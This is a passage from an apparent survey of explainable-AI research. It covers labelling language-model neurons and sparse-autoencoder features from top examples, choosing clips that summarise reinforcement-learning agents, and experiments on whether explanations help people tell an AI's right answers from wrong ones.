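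Each task had 13 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, so these results need confirmation from a larger and more typical group. Thinking aloud may have made participants more careful than usual, and answering the questions alone first may have strengthened their opinions. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces the participants with language models. The model is prompted to act as a participant in a study of reliance on AI and is given a census record, an AI's prediction, and two nearest neighbours with their true labels and the AI's predictions for them, much as in the income task. Such simulations could help designers compare many displays quickly. But they would need checking against people, particularly on how often the AI's errors on the neighbours are noticed, since a language model may pick up two wrong predictions in a short prompt more reliably than a busy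 person would on a screen.

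## Explaining a model component or an agent by examples

Examples can also explain what a model component or an agent does in general, such as which inputs activate a neuron or how a robot drives. The recipient sees a few cases and has to infer the rest, so her conclusions depend on how well those cases cover the possibilities.

### Top-activating examples

In a language model, each neuron computes a number, its *activation*, for every token. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers run the model on a large collection of text, sort the passages by the neuron's activation, and read the top ten or twenty. If these are all about songs, they might label the neuron "songs". They use the same method to name internal features, such as the nodes of an attribution graph. Many of these features come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to express the model's activations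 as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

Models have too many neurons for people to label them all. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They also used it to score the labels, on the principle that a good label should let someone predict the neuron's activations on new text. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a version of the procedure:

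1. The researchers run the model on 50,000 short passages and record the activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. They find the 20 passages with the highest activations and show five of them to GPT-4, which writes a label.
3. A second language model reads the label and predicts the activation on each token of ten other passages. Five of these activate the neuron strongly, and the other five are a random selection.
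4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 if the predictions are no better than guesses.

In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's labels scored poorly, and that people wrote better ones.

### What a high score can miss

Only about 0.6% of the neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these labels more thoroughly. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, then put them into sentences. On average, only 64% of these words activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for words that did activate it, and only 50% of those fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate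 on "Thursday" in one sentence, but did activate on a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

Among these labels, those with higher scores from GPT-4 did not do better on the new tests. To show how a wrong label can score well, Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring test can reveal the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label could get a perfect score in nearly every test.

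They also tested whether the neurons had the effects that their labels implied. For example, if a neuron represents the year when a model completes "The year after 2023 is", then replacing its activation with the one it has for a different year should change the model's answer to match. They found no evidence that the neurons had such effects.

### How researchers score labels now

Researchers now use several scores, mostly for SAE features. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four of them, using a language model as the judge:

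- *Simulation* is the older test, in which the judge predicts the activation on every token.
- In *detection*, the judge reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage have marks on them, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.
- *Purity* measures whether the passages with the highest activations are the ones that fit the label.

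Scoring feature labels costs more than generating them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to label 540 features and $45 on detection and fuzzing scores for those labels.

For Pythia-160M, a small language model, average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text, and average detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69. A detection score of 0.67 means that, given one passage that activates the feature and one that doesn't, the judge would rank them correctly about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by guessing.

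The scores of individual features were much less stable than these averages. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random sample of passages from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation, detection or purity scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as they would by chance. On Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Fuzzing scores also changed when the researchers reworded a label. An auditor who relies on one high-scoring label may therefore be relying on a score that was high by chance.

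Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a flaw in how some of the tests are built. The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for many features. Its software marks tokens in every passage so that a judge can't simply look for marks, but it marks more tokens in passages that don't activate the feature (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9 in passages that do). Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and only counts marks. Given the number of marks on the non-activating passages, the rule had an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. The language models don't seem to have been counting marks themselves, but their score alone is not evidence that a label is good, since a rule can beat it without reading the label.

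Chen then ran a simulation test on ordinary text without such cues. One judge's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right labels, and 0.013 when it read labels for other features. So the labels contained information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activations.

### Natural and synthetic images

Researchers can also generate examples for image networks. A program adjusts the pixels of a picture until the picture activates part of the network as strongly as possible. Some researchers expected these synthetic pictures to show more precisely than photographs what that part detects, because photographs also contain irrelevant things.

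In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether reference images help people predict what activates a feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. Participants saw reference images for a feature map and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance.

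| Reference images | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Nine most activating and nine least activating (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One most activating image, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

Photographs worked better in every condition, and experts did no better than laypeople. Adding the least activating images also tended to help, perhaps because they show the limits of the pattern, as criticisms do for prototypes.

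However, the researchers made the task as easy as possible by always pairing a new photograph that activated the feature map strongly with one that hardly activated it at all. Someone could get 92% on this test without knowing how the feature map would respond to an intermediate photograph.

### The same neuron in different datasets

People can also see a clear pattern in the top examples and be wrong about what it means. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. For neuron 221 in the last layer, they found a different pattern in each collection of text:

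| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions on the website Quora | They asked what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They began with a date and described an event |
| Novels | Somebody took an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

A researcher with only the Quora questions could easily have labelled this neuron "songs" and stopped there.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a neuron represents a particular concept.

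BERT represents similar sentences by similar lists of numbers, so the sentences furthest in any direction are often close together and tend to be alike. It is easy to mistake what they share for the meaning of the direction, but the furthest sentences in a different dataset will be about something else. In the same way, the ten most northerly houses in Britain are all in Shetland and the ten most northerly in France are all near Dunkirk, but "north" means neither place. Overeager annotators made the problem worse, since some found far more patterns than others.

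Some patterns did hold in all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each dataset into fifths by activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but of only 1.9% across all four.

### Better examples and causal tests

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a neuron's label on several datasets. A lower score on computer code than on novels doesn't always mean that the label is wrong, because the neuron might be specific to one kind of text. But van der Ben and colleagues found unstable scores even between two general collections of web pages, which a difference in subject can't easily explain.

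Another remedy is to include examples from the whole range of activations. If a feature activated strongly on song titles and moderately on anything in quotation marks, the top ten examples would show only the song titles. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore has a language model write each label from up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range. It also tests the labels on passages that activate a similar feature but not the labeled one, so a label that is too broad should score badly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) asks the judge to predict how strongly each document activates the feature, from not at all to the top band, which would lower the score of a label that fits only the extremes.

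Even a label that predicts every activation describes only what triggers the neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could make the network start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be used to count sentences. Top examples can't show which, however many there are, because they would be the same in both cases. A researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the output, as Birardi and Paulo did when they boosted the features for Texas. A label is best treated as a hypothesis until someone has done this.

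### How many clips to watch

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A person who has to decide whether to trust a self-driving car can't watch it in every situation, so she might watch some clips instead. If the car misbehaves in a share p of situations, and she watches n clips of randomly chosen situations, the probability that she sees at least one case of misbehaviour is

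1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 20, the probability is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. She would need about 300 clips for a 95% chance.

| How often the agent misbehaves | 20 clips | 100 clips | 300 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of situations | 64% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 1% of situations | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% of situations | 2% | 10% | 26% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/p clips, which is 3,000 if the agent misbehaves once in 1,000 situations.

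These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the clips are independent and she recognizes misbehaviour whenever she sees it. Twenty clips from one quiet drive may amount to a single situation. If she notices only half of the cases, her chance of catching a 1% fault in 300 clips falls from 95% to 78%.

### Choosing the moments that matter

Few people would watch 300 clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wrote a program that picks a few clips in which the agent's choice makes a big difference. It uses the agent's own estimates of how much reward it will get in future. If Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate for taking action a in situation s, the importance of the situation is the best action's value minus the worst's:

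I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In an empty corridor, an agent playing Pac-Man might predict 400 more points if it goes left and 395 if it goes right, so the moment's importance is the difference, 5. Next to a ghost, it might predict 400 if it flees and 50 if it doesn't, so the importance is 350. HIGHLIGHTS runs 50 games and keeps the five most important moments, with some of the play before and after each. Because these could all be similar, Amir and Amir also made a version that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This leaves room for less important moments of other kinds.

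The experiments used three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for choosing the better one. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing correctly were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. For example, if 60% of people had chosen correctly with random clips, about 78% would have done so with HIGHLIGHTS.

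The odds of identifying the better agent were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the agent's play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. Someone who watches an agent from the start until she runs out of time also sees only its early play, so she may be misled in much the same way.

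In the second experiment, with 48 people, the more varied summaries helped further when participants had to tell the two weaker agents apart. But people's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. In one comparison in the first experiment, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

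### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had a similar idea. They call a situation *critical* if acting at random there would be much worse than taking the best action, so they subtract the average value instead of the lowest:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold that the designer sets. The difference matters when there are many actions. Suppose three actions are worth 10 and a fourth is worth −90. HIGHLIGHTS gives this situation an importance of 100, although almost any action would do. By the other measure it scores only 25. If one action is worth 10 and the other three are worth −90, HIGHLIGHTS still gives 100, but the other measure rises to 75.

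To study how people respond to faults in such a summary, the researchers first showed 72 people a few critical states for a program that plays Pong, a simple table-tennis game. Participants who saw the program make the wrong move in one of these states trusted it much less. Others saw a set that lacked an important state, which implied that the program did not detect the need to act quickly there. They reported no less trust than people who saw a correct set. They were slightly more willing to take control from the program, but this difference could have been due to chance.

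In the main study, 60 people judged two programs that steer a car on a motorway. One had trained for longer and could handle some simple traffic situations that the other could not. Participants saw ten critical states for each program, ten randomly chosen states, or a minute of continuous driving. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse program than from the better one. People who saw random states rated the two about equally. The critical states also raised trust overall, making people less likely to take control from either program.

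### Clips that make an agent predictable

HIGHLIGHTS and critical-state methods both select high-stakes moments. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) instead select clips that would help a viewer predict the agent's actions. Their program trains a simple imitator on a set of clips and measures how well it predicts what the agent does elsewhere. It then searches for the set that produces the best imitator, much as a teacher would choose examples.

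The method was tested on a simulated car with a deliberate fault. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only ever accelerated or only ever slowed down. Each of 160 participants watched five clips, then saw pairs of scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Those who had watched a high-scoring set of clips were better at spotting the left-lane fault than those who had watched a low-scoring set. The study didn't include randomly chosen clips, so we can't tell how much the method improves on them.

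In an earlier pilot, participants had to pick out the agent they had seen in a summary. If the summary included a crash, they tended to match it with scenes of crashes, regardless of the agent's speed or how often it changed lanes. A summary of dramatic moments could easily have this effect.

### When chosen examples do better or worse than random ones

Choosing clips by a rule helps when the rule favours the situations where the agent fails. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 100 of the 10,000 situations in a recording. A program keeps the 1,000 most important situations and shows 20 of them at random.

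| Cases of misbehaviour among the 1,000 | Chance of seeing at least one in 20 clips |
|---|---|
| 80 | 81% |
| 10 (no better than random) | 18% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 0 | 0% |

In the last case, the viewer could watch all 1,000 clips and never see the fault. With random clips from the whole recording, she would eventually see it.

The rule can fail like this because HIGHLIGHTS and critical states usually rely on the agent's own values. If a car has never learned that red lights matter, it will give stopping and driving on about the same value. The importance of a red light is then close to zero, so the summary leaves it out. A viewer could notice that the summary has no red lights, but the Pong study suggests that she may not. Amir and Amir recognize the problem and propose combining the importance values of several agents, which would help if one of the others had learned about red lights. Rules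 that ignore importance may catch different faults. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes summaries that include situations the agent rarely meets or is uncertain about.

Random examples are also better for estimating how often something happens. If 3 out of 100 random clips show a crash, the crash rate is probably near 3%. If one clip in a HIGHLIGHTS summary shows a crash, the viewer learns that the agent can crash but not how often it does.

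Purely random examples can miss the inputs that activate a network component. If a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, 20 random passages will probably include none that activate it. A researcher can solve this by sampling from each band of activation strength. If she also records how common each band is, she can still work out how often the feature is active.

A viewer with a particular worry can do better than either approach. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool for searching recordings of an agent. Users describe through menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, such as a car moving from the top lane to the bottom one. Someone who suspected a problem in the left lane could ask for clips from that lane alone. If the car misbehaved in half of them, five chosen at random would include at least one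 failure 97% of the time. But she would already have to suspect the left lane, and she could search only for things an expert had built into the menus.

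## Whether these explanations help people tell right answers from wrong

People who read an explanation of a model's output usually still have to decide whether to accept the output. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether explanations improve this decision. The results appear to conflict, partly because researchers have measured success in different ways.

### What to measure

The most direct measure is how accurate a person is when she works with the model. This depends on three shares:

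accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of the model's answers that are right, r is the share of its right answers that the user accepts, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the user replaces with right ones. If the model is right 80% of the time, and the user accepts 95% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones, the user will be right 84% of the time.

Suppose she would have scored 70% alone. The model has raised her accuracy by 14 points, but she could have gained 10 of those points by accepting every answer without checking. Many researchers therefore look for *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the model together do better than either alone.

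*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures overreliance as the percentage of the model's wrong answers that people accept. This percentage depends on the number of options, because someone who guesses at random accepts half of the wrong answers to yes-or-no questions but a quarter when there are four options.

Measures of overreliance also don't cover what happens after a person rejects an answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories with a model that is right 10% of the time. Both can tell perfectly when the model is right, so neither overrelies on it. When they reject its answer and choose a category themselves, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Avery's final accuracy is therefore 82%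 and Blake's is 55%.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by outcomes. Two loan applicants might have identical records and get the same prediction, and then one repays the loan and the other defaults. Accepting the prediction would count as correct for one and as a mistake for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld call reliance appropriate whenever a person accepts the model's answer because she can expect it to do better than she would. This is a fairer way to judge a single decision. Over many decisions, though, luck should affect people with and without explanations about equally, so a difference in overreliance between the two groups is still informative.

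Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of their answers. A person's confidence is calibrated if she is right about 70% of the time when she is 70% sure, and so on for other levels. But someone who is right 75% of the time and always says "75%" is perfectly calibrated, and you can't tell from her confidence which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore need to check whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

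### Higher ratings without higher accuracy

People's answers about whether an explanation was useful or whether they understood it are a poor guide to their decisions, although asking is easier than measuring the decisions. Participants who used Lai and colleagues' relevance filter reported a better understanding of the model even on reviews where they judged no better. Most of Chen and colleagues' participants who preferred LIME scores had done better with examples.

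Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations raised accuracy, the AI was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. An explanation could raise their joint accuracy just by persuading people to defer to the AI, and using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

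Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as people working alone. Each of their 1,626 participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, within a few percentage points of what people had scored alone in pilot studies. The researchers paid a bonus for scores above 90% on the reviews, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

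One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlights chosen by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. Some groups saw an explanation for the AI's answer only, some also saw one for its second choice, and some saw the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low.

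On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than the AI or people working alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. In all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence.

The averages combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because the explanation made the answer more persuasive in both cases. On book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could get those reviews right alone, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

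An explanation that makes people accept more of a model's answers, whether right or wrong, can raise accuracy in one study and lower it in another, depending on how often the model is right. Suppose it raises the share of right answers that people accept by 5 percentage points and lowers the share of wrong answers that they correct by 10. Accuracy then rises by 3.5 points if the model is right 90% of the time, but falls by 2.5 points if it is right half the time. The explanation persuades people equally in both cases and makes them no better at telling right answers from wrong.

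Participants nevertheless liked the explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researcher's highlights, which also covered the AI's second choice when its confidence was low, said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions, where the explanations were written arguments. A designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the explanations, although they did not make people significantly more accurate.

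The AI's confidence was also hard to improve on as a guide to its mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven of them were among the 25 predictions it was least confident about. A person who reread only those 25 reviews could have caught nearly every mistake without any highlights.

### What an explanation is worth to an ideal reasoner

Guo and colleagues, who calculated how much information different explanations of chest X-rays contain, use decision theory to ask how much an explanation could help in principle. They define the value of a signal as the improvement in score that it would allow an ideal reasoner to achieve:

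value of V = (average score of the best action after seeing V) − (score of the best action without V)

In one example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. She scores 1 if she orders one and the patient has the disease, 0 if she orders one and the patient is healthy, and 0.5 if she doesn't order one. If 40% of patients have the disease and she knows nothing else, she should never order a biopsy, because ordering one scores 0.4 on average and not ordering one scores 0.5.

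Now suppose she has an X-ray of each patient. Half of the X-rays look suspicious, and 70% of those patients have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. If she biopsies only the patients with suspicious X-rays, she averages 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the X-rays raise her average by 0.1.

A program could add an AI's prediction and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. It computes the heatmap from the X-ray and the prediction, so an ideal reasoner who had both could work out the heatmap for itself. Any decision rule that uses the heatmap has an equivalent that doesn't, and so

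R(X-ray, prediction, heatmap) = R(X-ray, prediction)

where R is the best average score that anyone could achieve with that information. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem about the informativeness of signals by the statistician David Blackwell. The prediction is redundant for the same reason, since the AI computes it from the X-ray.

Explanations can still be useful. The ideal reasoner has no use for an AI because it already knows how likely any X-ray is to come from a patient with the disease. A real doctor lacks that knowledge, and may also be tired or look in the wrong place. If she has seen everything the AI saw, an explanation can help her only by making up for such limits. (If the AI had used a blood test that she hadn't seen, its prediction and explanation could also tell her something new about the patient.) A designer should therefore be able to say which human limit an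 explanation is meant to overcome.

### Three ways to value an explanation

Guo and colleagues use this reasoning to define three quantities:

- The *theoretical value* is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case. In our example it is 0.1. It depends only on the decision and not on which explanation the designer picks.
- The *human-complementary value* is the part of this gain that people's own decisions do not already capture.
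- The *behavioural value* is how much real people's scores change when researchers add the explanation.

Suppose the doctor recognizes only 60% of the suspicious X-rays, and is equally likely to miss one whether the patient is sick or healthy. She orders biopsies for 30% of her patients and averages 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56. The human-complementary value is 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04. If heatmaps help her recognize 80% of the suspicious X-rays, her average rises to 0.58. The behavioural value is then 0.02, half of the 0.04 available.

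Researchers can use the first two quantities to spot experiments that are unlikely to work. If people already use nearly all the information in a case, even a perfect explanation can add little. In the chest X-ray data, the explanations gave an ideal reasoner little information beyond what it could infer from the decisions in radiologists' reports. They could still have helped by drawing attention to something in the X-ray itself.

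### Real and random heatmaps

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's study of fake hotel reviews and the experiments with beer and book reviews by Bansal and colleagues.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | LIME heatmap | +0.10 |
| | Two similar reviews | +0.08 |
| | Heatmap of random words | +0.07 |
| Judging book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 |
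| Judging beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |

The random heatmaps highlighted words unrelated to the AI's reasons, but still produced most of the benefit. LIME's heatmaps added 0.10, and the choice of words can account for only 0.03 of that. Even this 0.03 may be due to chance, because the margins of error overlap.

People probably deferred to the AI more when its answers came with highlights, whatever the highlights were. In the study that Bansal and colleagues cite, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. At those rates, deferring on a review raises a person's chance of being right by 0.36. Deferring on about a fifth more of the reviews would therefore raise her accuracy by 0.07, even if she didn't learn to recognize any of the AI's mistakes. So a positive behavioural value is not evidence that people understood the explanation.

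Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to how well people could already do them unaided. Participants were poor at spotting fake reviews, so they had a lot to gain. Almost anyone can tell whether a beer review is positive, and most of the explanations added almost no information to people's own judgments. Testing a few people without explanations first would have shown that those explanations were unlikely to help.

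### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld offer a different account of why explanations so often fail. They argue that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the model reached it.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says that there is a way out, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, she can trust the AI blindly or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws its route, she can check whether it crosses a wall. In many famous computer science problems, too, a solution may take very long to find but little time to check.

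If a person checks an AI's answers perfectly, she accepts every right answer and solves the remaining cases alone. Her accuracy is then a + (1 − a) × h, where a is the AI's accuracy and h is her accuracy without help. If the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 83.5% of the time, this comes to 96.7%, so even an AI that is less accurate than she is can help her.

The same kind of explanation can help people check the answer to one question but not another. If someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia is enough to verify the answer. Highlights in a film review are not enough to verify whether the review is positive, because it can praise the special effects at length and then call the film terrible. Similarly, if someone wants to know which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit is not enough. Fok and Weld predict that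 the person would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

They concede that an explanation can sometimes reveal an error without establishing the right answer, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung. They think this is rare, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject a correct answer.

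Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, only three showed it, and in those three people did just as well with the AI's answers and confidence alone. Fok and Weld made these judgments after the results were public, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

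Fok and Weld's thesis leads them to consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. An AI might find the way out of a maze by some obscure calculation and draw the route afterwards. The route would misdescribe how the AI reached its answer, but it would be just as easy to check. Fok and Weld do not extend this claim to audits, where the auditor needs to know the AI's reasons.

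### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may not check an answer even if they can. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the risk of trusting the AI without checking. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

In five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some groups, it also highlighted its route, which crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

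| Maze | Effect of the highlighted route on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10 squares) | No detectable difference |
| Medium (25 × 25) | No detectable difference |
| Hard (50 × 50) | Less overreliance |

Participants could check the route in every maze, but being able to do so reduced overreliance only when the maze was hard to solve alone. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes too, and suggest that these were not difficult enough.

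Other participants saw the same route written out as directions ("left, up, right, up"). These helped no more than having no explanation, presumably because following them through a maze is tedious. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, participants relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

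The mazes were well suited to showing this effect because every mistake by the AI left a visible sign in the explanation. An explanation of a real model may not reveal its mistakes. For example, a model that misjudges a film review may highlight reasonable words, in which case checking the explanation carefully would only make the wrong answer look better.

### Is verifiability the right test?

Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's thesis because, in their view, it assumes that an explanation has to reveal the right answer by itself. In practice, they argue, a person reads the explanation together with the case and the prediction. A warning that the model is often wrong about similar cases does not reveal the answer, but it may lead the person to rely on their own knowledge at the right moment.

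A small experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reply. Participants saw examples of similar people for whom the AI had been wrong, which gave them reason to doubt a prediction without revealing the right answer. The examples still led to complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone.

Fok and Weld's thesis is still a useful guide to where explanations are most likely to work. If a person can confirm an answer directly, she does not need to know how reliable the model is, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer should not fool her. Many important answers cannot be confirmed directly. For example, nobody can verify today that a borrower will repay a loan next year. For such decisions, an explanation can at best indicate when the prediction deserves less trust.

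The maze studies also show that an explanation can be verifiable and still fail to reduce overreliance. The highlighted route and the written directions contained the same information, and a patient person could have checked either. An ideal reasoner would have done equally well with either explanation or with none. Only the highlighted route reduced overreliance, so it helped by making checking take less effort, which fits Guo and colleagues' theorem.

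### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, meaning it combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. It uses 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size is a single comparison, and one experiment can supply several. Guo and colleagues incorrectly cite the paper as a meta-analysis of 370 studies.

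Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with an AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

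Which side was stronger made a big difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
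| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong about it. If so, knowing the subject may do more than an explanation to help people judge when to rely on the AI.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to the results, and they suggest that researchers should give explanations less attention. This may go too far, because the analysis put highlighted mazes and highlighted film reviews in the same category, so the effects of helpful and harmful explanations could have cancelled out. They also say that the effect of explanations may depend on the type of AI, and that they had too few studies to find out.

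*AutoAnalysis*, published by the same researchers in October 2026, uses AI agents to find new studies, extract the results and update the averages. It covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with an AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

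This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But we would expect this if explanations made people defer more to AIs that are better than they are. Gains were also larger when the AI was better than the people. The analysis does not report that explanations helped people and AIs working together outperform both people alone and AIs alone. The researchers call the finding exploratory because studies that included explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

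### Explanations next to the evidence

Chatbots now often give a written explanation with links to sources, so users can read the explanation, check the sources or do both. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 208 people. Each participant saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, but it was wrong about half of them. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and then chose to use the verdict or do more research.

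Three groups saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the third read no explanation.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
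| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 3.80 | 3.32 |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, or to how confident they were in their decisions. People still rated them as more helpful than no explanation, and opened fewer documents when given one. The explanations quoted or summarized the documents, so they may have saved some people from reading everything. This is useful when the summary is accurate, but when it isn't, readers skip the text that would have shown them the mistake.

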